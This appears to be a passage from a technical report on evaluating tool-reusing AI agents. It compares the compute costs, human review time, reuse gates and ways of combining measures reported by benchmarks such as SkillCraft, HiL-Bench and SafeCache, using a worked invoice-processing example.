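| ReasoningBank | 39.3% | 82,600 | 24.6% | 81,000 | 37.0% | 101,900 |

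The plain agent had the highest average success rate with all three models and used the fewest tokens with two of them. With the third, GPT-5.4-mini, AWM and ReasoningBank used fewer tokens per task. But dividing tokens per task by the success rate gives about 276,000 tokens per success for the plain agent, compared with 328,000 for AWM and 330,000 for ReasoningBank.

The results were closer on WorkArena-L1, a set of office-software tasks that Hajimiri and colleagues tested only with Qwen. The plain agent and ReasoningBank both scored 55.6%. AWM scored 53.5% but used slightly fewer tokens per success than the plain agent, though this difference in tokens is well within the variation between runs.

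Counting only the calls that write to and retrieve from a library can miss most of the tokens it adds. On WebArena's shopping tasks with Gemini, AWM used about 22,800 more tokens per task than a plain agent with the same 10 steps. Writing and retrieving workflows took 6,300 of these. The other 16,500, nearly three quarters of the increase, were in the calls that did the task itself, largely because AWM adds retrieved workflows to the prompt at every step.

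This is an equal-budget comparison, which tests how best to spend a fixed amount. Comparing results with the library on and off measures its total effect. That comparison is still valid, as Zhang points out, but it can't show that the library is an efficient use of the money.

The results for ASI on the site-administration tasks, again with Gemini, show how the two comparisons can disagree.

| Agent | Success | Tokens per task |
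|---|---|---|
| Plain, 10 steps | 48.7% | 103,500 |
| ASI, 10 steps | 52.8% | 139,400 |
| Plain, 15 steps, shortened pages | 55.7% | 99,000 |

Adding ASI to the plain 10-step agent raised success by about 4 points, but the plain agent with 15 steps scored about 3 points higher than ASI and used 29% fewer tokens. Averaged over all four WebArena sites, ASI did not raise success. The plain 10-step agent scored 41.4%, compared with 41.0% for ASI and 39.3% for AWM.

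The compute budgets were only roughly equal. A strict test would set a compute cap in advance and say how each agent may divide it, because actual use depends on how the run goes. This test used a 15-step limit instead, and on a few tasks the plain agent used more compute than the other agents. That imbalance probably didn't decide the result. When Hajimiri and colleagues gave every agent five more steps on three of the sites, the plain agent averaged 48.6% with 106,200 tokens per task, compared with 47.4% and 145,600 for ASI.

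Step counts can understate how many actions an agent takes. ASI's functions contain about 2.4 basic actions on average. If each function call counts as one step, ASI can take more than 10 basic actions within its 10-step limit.

The study is strong evidence against assuming that agents benefit from learning as they go, but weaker evidence against stored tools in general. Some of the stored material was poor. With Gemini, about half the times AWM wrote workflows on the shopping tasks, it did so after attempts that had actually failed. The tasks also have less in common than processing a stack of invoices would, and Hajimiri and colleagues acknowledge that a library might do better on repetitive work. Their comparison doesn't cover libraries built before deployment, which can spread the work of building them over many uses.

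Learning on the job also prevents agents from working in parallel, because each task has to finish before the next can use what the agent learned. With 10 copies of a plain agent, the office could do 1,000 one-minute invoices in 100 minutes. One learning agent that averaged 31 seconds per invoice would need 8.6 hours. If the library stayed fixed during the run, 10 copies could share it and finish in about 51 minutes.

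### Where stored skills cut the bill

Chen, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCraft*, found much larger savings on tasks designed to require the same chain of tool calls several times. Their benchmark has 126 of these tasks, such as analysing the history of five code repositories. In skill mode, the agent can save a chain as code and run it again, while in the baseline it has only the basic tools. A turn is one exchange with the model.

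| Model | Tokens | Money | Turns | Tool calls | Successes, baseline to skill mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −79% | −75% | −52% | −54% | 109 to 114 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −71% | −74% | −33% | −36% | 119 to 121 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −54% | −49% | +13% | −41% | 108 to 116 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | −42% | −39% | +24% | −29% | 55 to 56 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | −11% | −8% | −6% | −7% | 117 to 119 |

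Gemini and Kimi took more turns but used far fewer tokens, because the extra turns for choosing and checking skills were short. The code also passes results directly from one tool to the next, so the model doesn't have to read and repeat them. AWM instead adds text to the prompt, which helps explain why the two studies' results differ so much.

Chen and colleagues averaged the savings only over tasks that succeeded in both modes, so these figures leave out the cost of failures. For GPT-5.2, the average cost per task fell from $1.77 to $0.43. If failed tasks cost the same as successful ones, the cost per success would be about $2.05 in the baseline and $0.48 in skill mode. Even if each failure in skill mode cost ten times as much as a success, the cost per success would be $0.88, so the saving for this model doesn't depend on the missing costs.

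It is less clear how much of the saving comes from reuse. Skill mode lets the agent combine tool calls in code, which would save tokens even if the agent never reused the code. Separating the two effects would require a baseline agent that can write code but not store it.

Reusing skills saved fewer tokens when the skills came from tasks of a different difficulty. Chen and colleagues had Claude and Gemini use skills from easy tasks on hard ones, and skills from hard tasks on easy ones, which reduced token use by 19% to 41%. Claude used 76% fewer tokens when it applied skills from hard tasks to hard tasks, but these appear to have been the same tasks the skills came from. These comparisons also seem to leave out the tokens used to make the skills.

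A poor skill library can increase token use. In a small test with eight hard tasks, skills written by Claude cut token use by 54% to 81% for all four models. With skills written by MiniMax, the change ranged from an 18% decrease to a 48% increase. Letting skills call other skills also raised GPT-5.2's token use from 0.26 million to 0.60 million per task, and its success rate fell from 90% to 79%.

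### Who pays to fill the store

The measured saving from reuse also depends on how the work of producing stored results is counted. Heng tested this with an agent doing 28 data-analysis tasks. In 24 of them, the agent handled several requests that could share earlier results, such as a cleaned table and then a trained model. Heng counted using a stored result as zero work and compared two ways of running the agent. The eager version runs any step that is ready until it has met the request, while the lazy version runs only the steps that the request needs.

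| Version | Tokens without a store | Tokens with a store | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 698,928 | 291,942 | 58% |
| Lazy | 594,328 | 294,933 | 50% |

With the store, the two versions use almost the same number of tokens. The store saves the eager version more because that version wastes more to begin with. Some of its unnecessary steps happen to produce results that later requests need, and it then reuses those results from the store. An evaluator who reported only the saving would favour the more wasteful version.

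The total over the whole series of requests is a fairer measure because it includes the time and compute used to fill the store. Counting each reuse as zero also leaves out the time and compute the office would need to search the store, run the gate and read the result. Totals are more reliable than results for single tasks, too. When Heng ran the same model twice under identical conditions, the lazy version's saving changed by more than 20 percentage points on a tenth of the requests, but total token use differed by 1.3%.

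Doing work early can still be worthwhile if people are waiting for the result. In Heng's replays of scientific workflows, 29% to 41% of the lazy version's spending went on work that the eager version had already finished when the request arrived. In other tests, on programs written for the purpose, the agent guessed what later requests would need and did some of the work in advance. This reduced waiting by 11% to 22% at no extra cost when later requests used all the advance work. When they used only part of it, or when changes made some of it out of date, the agent typically spent 8% to 25% more to cut waiting by 8% to 20%. When later requests used very little of it, the agent spent 30% more and saved no time. Heng measured waiting in rounds of work, so the reductions may be different in seconds.

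## Human effort

Token counts and processor time don't measure the time of people who instruct the agent, check its work and fix its mistakes. A task can count as a useful success even if it took a lot of human work, because the definition excludes only tasks that a person took over. People spend this time on seven kinds of work.

| Work | In the invoice office | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
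| Specifying the task | A clerk writes the instructions for a batch of invoices | Timed log |
| Answering questions | A clerk tells the agent which country a supplier is in | Time from opening the question to replying |
| Approving actions | A manager reads and approves a payment | Time spent on the approval screen |
| Taking tasks over | A clerk enters an invoice by hand | Timed log |
| Checking results | A clerk compares an entry with the invoice | Timing a random sample of checks |
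| Repairing errors | A clerk corrects a wrong date and informs the supplier | Timed log, linked to the original invoice |
| Reviewing and maintaining the library | A clerk tests the date reader and deletes outdated tools | Timed log or diary |

### Why a count is not a measure of minutes

A timed log records when a person starts and stops each piece of work. It is the most direct measure, but it works badly when people do several things at once. In a February update on its developer productivity research, METR (2026) called its measurements of time per task unreliable for developers who ran several AI agents at the same time. If a clerk supervises three agents for an hour and logs an hour for each, the log shows three times the real effort.

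In a sampled diary, people record what they are doing when prompted at random moments. Suppose the clerks work 300 hours during the run and answer 400 prompts, 60 of them (15%) while working for the agent. Their estimated time working for the agent is then 15% of 300 hours, or 45 hours, with a 95% interval of roughly 34 to 56. The diary interrupts people less than a log, but it can't link the time to particular invoices or tools.

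Asking people afterwards how much time they spent or saved is less reliable. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group for how much AI tools increased the value of their work. METR suspects this is because the staff knew of earlier findings that people's impressions of AI's benefits differ from the measured effects.

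Counting interventions is the easiest way to measure human effort, because the agent's log usually contains them, but one intervention can take five seconds and another an hour. Suppose the agent starts asking more questions, so that 100 one-minute answers replace 40 takeovers of 15 minutes each. The number of interventions rises from 40 to 100, while the time falls from 10 hours to 1 hour 40 minutes.

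### Forty-five hours for 1,000 invoices

The office can now add people's time to the ledger.

| Work | Number | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 80 | 15 | 20 |
| Repairs of wrong reuses | 45 | 20 | 15 |
| Incidents (unapproved payments) | 5 | 60 | 5 |
| Library review | | | 5 |
| Total | | | 45 |

Forty-five hours works out to 3.4 minutes for each of the 785 useful successes. The five incidents made up 4% of the 130 interventions but took an eighth of the total intervention time.

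This total includes no further work on the other 85 failed invoices. A real office would probably have to pay those suppliers too. Repairing the 85 invoices at 20 minutes each would add 28 hours and raise the average to 5.6 minutes per useful success.

The total also leaves out time spent on instructions, questions, routine approvals and checking, even though a clerk can't correct a wrong date until someone finds it. If a clerk spent one minute checking each of the 900 invoices the agent finished, this would add 15 hours to the original 45 and raise the average to 4.6 minutes.

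Staff time can easily cost more than reuse saves in computing. If a clerk costs $30 an hour, the 45 hours cost $1,350, compared with $301 for running the agent and building the library. A 20-minute repair costs $10 and each reuse saves $0.30 in computing, so one repair cancels the saving from about 33 reuses.

The 45 repairs cost $450, while the 530 reuses save only $159. The library may still be a good investment, because an agent without one also makes mistakes. To compare agents with and without a library, the office has to treat their errors alike. If it repairs wrong reuses but drops invoices that the agent got wrong when working from scratch, the library will look worse than it is.

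### Asking too much

An agent can do a task correctly and still waste its user's time. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 58 ride-booking tasks in Chinese. People first played the booking agent, and their median numbers of messages and tool calls became the reference for each task. Anything an AI agent uses beyond those numbers counts as excess.

In one task, a user wanted an airport pickup and twice told the agent to handle the details. The agent asked for the same address three times. It booked the ride but sent the user 18 messages, seven more than the reference.

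In RideWay, a failed run scores zero. A successful run starts at 1, and each excess tool call multiplies its score by 0.88 and each excess message by 0.78. Han and colleagues derived these weights from people's choices between pairs of successful runs. One excess message counts about as much as two excess tool calls (90% interval 1.4 to 3).

But the combined score is a poor measure of human effort. The airport run also had one excess tool call, so it scored 0.16. In another task, an agent made 18 excess tool calls but sent no excess messages, and it scored 0.11. The second agent wasted more computing, but its user had nothing extra to read or answer. Evaluators who care about people's time should therefore report excess messages separately.

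Even the number of excess messages doesn't measure how much time a person would spend. A language model played the users, and a real person might take two seconds to confirm a booking but five minutes to find a flight number.

### Asking too little

An agent that never asks questions can create more work for people than one that asks too often. Suppose an invoice is dated 03/04/2026 and nothing on it identifies the supplier's country, so the date could mean March 4 or April 3. If a clerk needs one minute to answer a question and 20 minutes to fix a wrong date, asking saves time on average when the agent's guess has more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

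Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents know when to ask for help. They took 300 programming and database tasks and made three to five necessary facts in each missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The agent typically discovers these problems only as it works, and it can ask at any point. The table counts a task as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

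| Model and tasks | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
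| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |

The agents were bad at asking, but the fall in solved tasks exaggerates how bad, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four only 14% of the time. Newer models may also do better. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask, and both its questions and its success rate improved.

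The last two columns are the most useful for estimating human effort. An agent that misses gaps leaves errors for people to repair, and one that asks irrelevant questions wastes the time of whoever answers. Trinh and colleagues combine the two rates into their harmonic mean, Ask-F1. An agent that covered 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, would score 14.5%. Ask-F1 penalizes irrelevant questions, but a low score doesn't show which of the two problems an agent has. The benchmark also doesn't measure human time, because a language model answered the questions.

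### When review becomes the limit

If agents produce work faster than people can check it, either the work waits or people check less of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues normally review before merging.

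By April 2026, output per active developer had doubled. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
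| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares and the growth in volume suggest that the number of pull requests with a commented review rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote about three such reviews a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled per reviewer. Pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold. The company kept up with the growth mainly by having people look closely at a smaller share of the code.

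This did no obvious harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, but He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems.

AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than comparable ones by the same author. This is elapsed time, so it includes hours when nobody was working on the request. Evidence is mixed on whether AI-written code goes through more rounds of review. He et al. found no increase, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds.

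A figure from OpenAI has the same limitation. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents in the previous six months involved at least one intervention. The task lengths are estimates of how long a person would take. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out uncertain cases.

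OpenAI takes this as evidence that agents still need a lot of human steering on complex tasks. But it doesn't define an intervention further or report how long interventions took, so a one-word reply might count the same as half an hour of debugging. Some researchers may also have stepped in when the agent would have succeeded anyway. The figure excludes failed tasks, which may take up the most human time.

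Neither study measures tool reuse directly. Reuse could ease the review problem, because a person can review a stored tool once and the agent can then use it hundreds of times. It could also make the problem worse if agents add tools faster than anyone can review them.

### How effort gets hidden

Token counts don't include human work on the library, such as the time experts spent curating the skills in SkillsBench. People may also rewrite descriptions, merge duplicates and delete bad tools between runs, then say the agent built the library by itself. An evaluator should log every human edit and call a library automatic only if there were none.

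If a clerk in the invoice office spent an hour correcting each of the library's 12 tools, the work would add 0.9 minutes per useful success over the first 1,000 invoices. If the tools stayed in use for 10,000 similar invoices, it would add 0.09 minutes.

Evaluations can also leave out the time of the people the agent serves. A supplier who has to send the same tax number three times does unpaid work that staff logs don't record. A company's spending figures can omit its employees' time too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one AI coding tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and they point out that these figures exclude engineering and review time.

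When people approve an agent's actions without reading them, human effort looks low because they barely check the work. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. An evaluator shouldn't count these sessions as supervised, though skipping approval may be reasonable for low-risk work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI were closed without an explicit review.

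The office can test its approvals by planting errors in a test copy of the payment system. If a manager approves 15 of 20 payments that list the wrong bank account, the approval step catches only a quarter of such errors. Very short approval times are another warning sign, although a simple payment may need only a few seconds.

### When timing people is impractical

If timing everyone is too intrusive or expensive, the office can time a random sample of each kind of work and multiply the average time by the number of cases. For example, if a sample of 20 of the 80 takeovers averages 15 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10, the estimated total is 20 hours, with a 95% interval of roughly 14 to 26. The office should time all five incidents, because there are so few and one could take a whole day.

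Message logs can give a rough estimate of human time without anyone timing the work. In another February note, METR (2026) estimated how long staff worked with coding agents by counting the 10-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message. It counted each window once, even if the person was using several agents. With this method, a five-second reply counts as 10 minutes, and half an hour of reading without sending a message isn't counted.

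If the office can't time even a sample, it can report the counts with a plausible range of times for each type of event. Suppose a takeover takes 10 to 20 minutes, a repair 10 to 30, and an incident 30 to 120. With 5 hours of library review, the total is between 28 and 64 hours, or 2.2 to 4.9 minutes per useful success. The assumed time per repair contributes most to this uncertainty, accounting for 15 of the 36 hours between the two totals.

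## How to report the measures together

A system is often better on some measures and worse on others. Suppose the accounts office tries a stricter gate on the same 1,000 invoices. The agent now reuses a stored tool on 300 of the 600 invoices where the tool fits and is permitted, on 6 of the 300 where it doesn't fit, and on none of the 100 where it is forbidden. It declines the tool on the other 694. If these turn out as the declined invoices did in the ledger, 486 succeed, 118 go to a person and 90 fail. If 95% of the good reuses succeed, as before, they add 285 successes, making 771 in total, or 77.1%.

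The ledger's looser gate has a higher useful success rate (78.5%), a lower false refusal rate (20% against 50%) and a lower compute cost ($301 against $368). The stricter gate allows fewer wrong and unsafe reuses and takes less staff time (36.5 hours against 45).

### Four ways to choose between systems

The office could publish every measure in a table without a total, so that readers with different priorities can use the same results. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) recommends reporting raw measures before combining them, because a combined figure can hide a cost that has only moved elsewhere. For example, the stricter gate saves 13 hours of repairs but adds 9.5 hours of takeovers. However, a table without a total doesn't settle which system to choose, and anyone who already prefers one system can quote only the rows where it does better.

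With limits, the office sets a maximum for each serious error, rejects any system that exceeds one, and picks the remaining system with the most useful successes. This suits harms that no amount of extra success should excuse, such as unapproved payments. But an agent can meet a limit on errors by doing almost nothing, so the office also needs a minimum for useful success. A small test may not show whether a system meets a limit. If the limit for unsafe reuse is 2% of forbidden invoices, the looser gate fails, with a rate of 5%. The stricter gate had no unsafe reuse on 100 such invoices, but its true rate could still be about 3%, so this test is too small to show that it meets the limit.

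A frontier compares systems without using limits or weights. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The frontier consists of the systems that no other system dominates. It is safe to discard the rest, since nobody should want them, but this discards fewer systems as the number of measures grows. It also keeps extreme systems. For example, an agent that refuses every invoice is on the frontier because no other system beats it on cost or harm. Both of the office's gates are on the frontier too, so this method doesn't help to choose between them.

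A weighted sum converts every measure into money. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, use one to value additions to customer-service agents:

value = *V* × (rise in success rate) + *L* × (fall in false-pass rate) − added cost

Here *V* is the value of a success, and *L* is the loss from a false pass, which is a wrong result that the system accepts as complete. The study compared prewritten plans, a checker that reviews the end of the conversation, and a full package containing both and more. The table gives each one's value per task compared with a plain agent, averaged over three values of *V*.

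| Addition | False pass costs $2 | False pass costs $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | $1.97 | $35.13 |
| Checker | $1.53 | $97.31 |
| Full package | $0.55 | $99.20 |

Plans are the best addition if a false pass costs $2 and the worst if it costs $200. The experiment can't measure that cost, so the owner has to estimate it, but a rough estimate is often enough. The full package lowers success by 4.1 points, cuts false passes by 49.8 points and adds 9.5 cents per task. If a success is worth $5, the package is worth using once a false pass costs more than (0.095 + 5 × 0.041) / 0.498, or about $0.60. An owner who knows only that a false pass costs at least a few dollars can therefore already choose the package over the plain agent.

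A weighted sum hides any cost that its formula omits. The checker rejected 83 of 137 wrong results but also 16 of 92 correct ones, and the formula still counts those 16 as successes. If a success is worth $20 and rejection destroys that value, the formula omits an average loss of about $1.40 per task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they also leave out the cost of human review.

The office can combine the four methods. It should always publish the table, set limits on the few harms it won't accept in exchange for gains on other measures, and drop the dominated systems. It should assign weights to the measures only to compare the systems that remain.

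### CLEAR and the trouble with one score

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) proposes a report called CLEAR, which covers cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability. Efficacy is the success rate. Assurance includes policy adherence, the share of policy-critical actions that break no policy. Reliability is the chance of several successes in a row. Mehta ran six agents on 300 business tasks and repeated 60 of them ten times to measure reliability.

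CLEAR also combines the five measures into a weighted score. It uses success, policy adherence and reliability unchanged, and rescales cost and latency to run from 0 to 1 across the agents compared. The last column of the table applies this formula with equal weights, counting cost as 1 for the cheapest agent and 0 for the most expensive, and latency as 1 for the fastest and 0 for the slowest.

| Agent | Success | Cost per task | Latency | Policy adherence | Eight successes in a row | Combined score |
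|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-Tuned | 70.3% | $0.27 | 3.8 | 0.93 | 72.8% | 0.87 |
| ReAct-GPT-o3 | 68.7% | $0.31 | 4.2 | 0.85 | 52.1% | 0.80 |
| Plan-Execute | 71.9% | $1.24 | 6.8 | 0.88 | 64.5% | 0.74 |
| ToolFormer | 69.5% | $1.89 | 5.9 | 0.82 | 55.7% | 0.70 |
| ReAct-GPT4 | 72.3% | $2.87 | 8.4 | 0.89 | 58.3% | 0.63 |
| Reflexion | 74.1% | $5.12 | 12.7 | 0.91 | 61.2% | 0.45 |

The table is more useful than the combined score. Equal weights don't give the measures equal influence, because the success rates differ by only 5.4 points while cost and latency cover the whole range from 0 to 1. The gap between the best and worst success rates changes the combined score by 0.01, and the gap in cost changes it by 0.20. The score also depends on which other agents are compared. Without Reflexion, Plan-Execute's score would fall from 0.74 to 0.64.

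The frontier Mehta reports (ReAct-GPT-o3, Plan-Execute and Domain-Tuned) doesn't match the table. Domain-Tuned beats ReAct-GPT-o3 in every column, so ReAct-GPT-o3 is not on the frontier. Mehta calls Reflexion dominated, but it is on the frontier because no other agent has a higher success rate. ReAct-GPT4 is also on the frontier. Applying a minimum standard instead gives a different result. Mehta suggests that critical work needs at least an 80% chance of eight successes in a row, and none of the six agents reaches that.

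Domain-Tuned's reliability figure (its chance of eight successes in a row) is higher than its ordinary success rate, which would be impossible if both were measured on the same tasks. Either the 60 repeated tasks were easier than the rest, or one of the figures is wrong.

To test the score, Mehta asked 15 people who lead AI deployments in companies to rate how ready the agents were. The combined score correlated at 0.83 with their ratings, compared with 0.41 for success alone, which is evidence that such people care about more than success. *AgentStripes* (2026), a proposal for grading the maturity of agents, describes this result as a correlation with ratings of readiness, which is more accurate than Mehta's claim that the score predicts success in production. CLEAR has no measure of false refusal or human time, so an owner of a tool library would have to add both.

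### Limits first, then as much safe reuse as possible

SafeCache, the semantic cache by Pan and colleagues, shows how limits can set a gate as well as judge it. For each new request, it finds the most similar stored answer and extracts the conditions under which that answer was safe, such as who had authorization or which version of a record was current. It compares these conditions with the new request, and the comparison produces a risk score, an uncertainty score and a warning if any condition is plainly contradicted. The router then has three choices:

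- **Reuse** the stored answer if the questions are similar enough, risk and uncertainty are low, and there is no contradiction.
- **Verify** it with a language model if it misses that standard but meets a looser one. A contradiction rules out direct reuse but still allows verification if the questions are very similar.
- **Redo** the work in all other cases, including when the verifier rejects the answer or the budget for verifier calls has run out.

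Pan and colleagues choose the thresholds for these decisions on a separate calibration set. They discard every candidate policy in which more than a share α of the stored answers returned are unsafe, or the verifier handles more than a share *B* of requests. Of the rest, they pick the one with the most safe reuse, breaking ties first by fewer unsafe answers and then by fewer verifier calls. If no policy meets both caps, SafeCache redoes everything.

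The data consist of 3,225 pairs, each with a stored answer and a new request, and reuse is valid in 1,667 of them. Pan and colleagues split the data 20 times into sets for fitting, calibration and testing, and averaged the results. The table gives all three SafeCache settings and the loosest and strictest settings of the other methods. GPTCache and this simplified version of vCache compare only the wording of the two questions. Cache-Me also uses a model to check whether the questions match, ContextCache also compares the conversations, and Conditional-PPL tests how plausible the stored answer is as a reply to the new question.

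| Cache and setting | Safe reuse, share of requests | Unsafe, share of answers reused | Unsafe, share of requests | Estimated time, no cache = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCache, α = 0, *B* = 16% | 36.4% | 0.2% | 0.06% | 0.65 |
| SafeCache, α = 0, *B* = 30% | 40.2% | 0.4% | 0.15% | 0.61 |
| SafeCache, α = 2.5%, *B* = 30% | 40.9% | 0.4% | 0.17% | 0.61 |
| GPTCache, threshold 0.70 | 43.4% | 21.2% | 11.7% | 0.45 |
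| GPTCache, 0.90 | 39.7% | 10.4% | 4.6% | 0.56 |
| vCache, 0.95 | 38.6% | 6.0% | 2.5% | 0.59 |
| vCache, 0.99 | 38.5% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.61 |
| Cache-Me, 0.75 | 42.7% | 12.7% | 6.2% | 0.54 |
| Cache-Me, 0.95 | 38.6% | 4.0% | 1.6% | 0.62 |
| ContextCache | 42.8% | 18.5% | 9.7% | 0.47 |
| Conditional-PPL, Max-F1 | 19.1% | 9.8% | 2.1% | 0.82 |
| GroundedCache, adapted | 0.5% | 2.1% | 0.01% | 1.00 |

The fourth column converts the published rates to a share of all requests. For GPTCache at 0.70, 78.8% of reused answers are safe, and 43.4% of requests receive a safe reused answer, so the cache reuses an answer on 43.4 / 0.788 = 55.1% of requests. The other 21.2% of reused answers are unsafe, which is 11.7% of all requests. The raw counts over all 20 splits give 1,576 of 13,911, or 11.3%. The two figures differ slightly because the published rates are averages of the 20 splits.

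Whether GroundedCache looks safer than SafeCache depends on the denominator. Its unsafe rate is several times higher than SafeCache's as a share of reused answers, but the lowest in the table as a share of all requests. The second rate is low because this adapted version reused only 67 answers in 13,911 requests, and two of those answers were unsafe.

The table also shows why a frontier may need limits. No cache dominates GPTCache at 0.70, because it has the most safe reuse and the lowest cost. It therefore stays on the frontier, even though about one request in nine gets an unsafe answer. Limiting unsafe answers to 1% of requests would remove it. SafeCache's third setting dominates vCache at 0.99, but by small margins.

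The verifier accounts for much of SafeCache's advantage. With *B* at 16%, redoing everything that would have gone to the verifier cuts safe reuse by 13.1 points. Reusing all of it without a check adds only 0.3 points of safe reuse and raises the unsafe share of reused answers by 0.8 points. The verifier accepted 9 of the 50 unsafe answers it checked, and those were the only unsafe answers SafeCache returned at this setting.

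Meeting a cap in calibration doesn't guarantee meeting it later. Two of the settings allow no unsafe answers in calibration. On test data, the first returned 9 unsafe answers among 4,968 reused ones and exceeded its cap in 9 of the 20 splits. The second returned 21 among 5,478 and exceeded its cap in 12 splits. The setting with a cap of 2.5% stayed under it in all 20 splits. An office that needs a certain limit in practice should therefore calibrate to a stricter one and then check the result on fresh tasks.

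SafeCache is weaker evidence on borrowed approvals. At its safest setting, it returned no unsafe answers in the authorization cases, but there were only 240 of these across all 20 splits, and some appeared in more than one split. The delays are also estimated from the number of calls, not measured.

An invoice gate could work the same way, with a clerk or a second model as the verifier. The agent would run the date reader on familiar British layouts, ask for a check when the supplier's country is unclear, and read the date from scratch when the address is American.

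### Putting a price on the two gates

The office can now compare its own gates in money. Suppose an hour of staff time costs $50 once overheads are included. The looser gate is the better choice only if

14*v* > 357.80 + 5*H* + 39*W*

The left side is the benefit of the looser gate, and the right side is what it costs.

- **14*v***: the looser gate has 14 more useful successes (785 against 771), each worth *v* dollars.
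- **357.80**: it takes 8.5 more hours of staff time, which cost $425, and saves $67.20 in computing.
- **5*H***: it makes five more unsafe reuses. *H* is the average harm of each beyond the hour that staff spend on it, such as money the office can't recover.
- **39*W***: it makes 39 more wrong reuses (45 against 6). *W* is the harm of each beyond the 20-minute repair, such as a late fee.

If *H* and *W* are both zero, *v* has to be more than $25.56. If *H* is $100 and *W* is $5, *v* has to be more than $75.20. If one of the five unapproved payments goes to a fraudster and the office loses $10,000, *H* averages $2,000, and *v* has to be more than about $740 even if *W* is zero.

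A clerk can enter an invoice in 15 minutes, which costs $12.50, so an extra success is rarely worth much more than that unless delay is expensive. On these figures, the stricter gate is better. If staff time cost $30 an hour, a clerk's entry would cost only $7.50, but *v* would still have to exceed $13.41 for the looser gate to be better.

The inequality gives no value to an invoice that a person completes, so it may seem to undervalue the stricter gate. The office can test whether this matters by changing the rule.

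| What the office counts | The looser gate wins if |
|---|---|
| Useful successes only | 14*v* > 357.80 + 5*H* + 39*W* |
| Every invoice that ends up right, including takeovers and repaired errors | 20*v* > 357.80 + 5*H* + 39*W* |
| The same, with staff also repairing all other failures at 20 minutes each | 0 > 24.47 + 5*H* + 39*W* |

In the second row, the looser gate leaves 85 failed invoices unrepaired and the stricter gate leaves 105, a difference of 20. In the third row, every invoice ends up correct with either gate, so *v* no longer affects the comparison. The looser gate then can't be the better choice, though the difference in cost is only $24.47 if the errors do no further harm.

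### How certain the differences are

Each rate needs an interval that shows how far it could be from the true rate by chance. The Wilson interval works well for small counts. For *k* events in *n* cases, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 5 unsafe reuses in 100 forbidden invoices, this gives 2.2% to 11.2%. For none in 100 it gives 0% to 3.7%, whereas the simpler textbook formula would give an interval of no width at all. (The 3% limit used earlier is slightly lower because all of its 5% risk of error is on one side.)

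The useful success rate is 78.5% with the looser gate (interval 75.8% to 80.9%) and 77.1% with the stricter one (74.4% to 79.6%). Both gates handled the same invoices, so the office should compare the results invoice by invoice, which is more precise than comparing two separate intervals. The interval for the difference depends on how many invoices succeed with only one of the gates. The looser gate's lead of 14 invoices would be significant only if there were no more than about 50 such invoices.

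The number of invoices whose outcome changes is probably higher. Suppose the stricter gate declines everything the looser gate declines, plus 224 more invoices: 44 where the looser gate reused an unsuitable or forbidden tool, and 180 others. If fresh work succeeds on 70% of each group, the stricter gate gains about 31 successes on the 44 and loses at least 45 on the 180. At least 76 invoices then change outcome, and the 95% interval for the looser gate's lead is −0.3 to 3.1 points. Chance differences between runs would widen that interval. A 1.4-point lead on 1,000 invoices therefore doesn't establish which gate succeeds more often. The office would need to run about 3,000 invoices through both gates to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

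The gates differ more clearly in wrong reuse (11.4% to 19.5% against 0.9% to 4.3%) and false refusal (17.0% to 23.4% against 46.0% to 54.0%), where the intervals are far apart. The difference in unsafe reuse is borderline. If the gates were equally safe and five forbidden invoices each went wrong with exactly one gate, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all five went wrong with the same gate.

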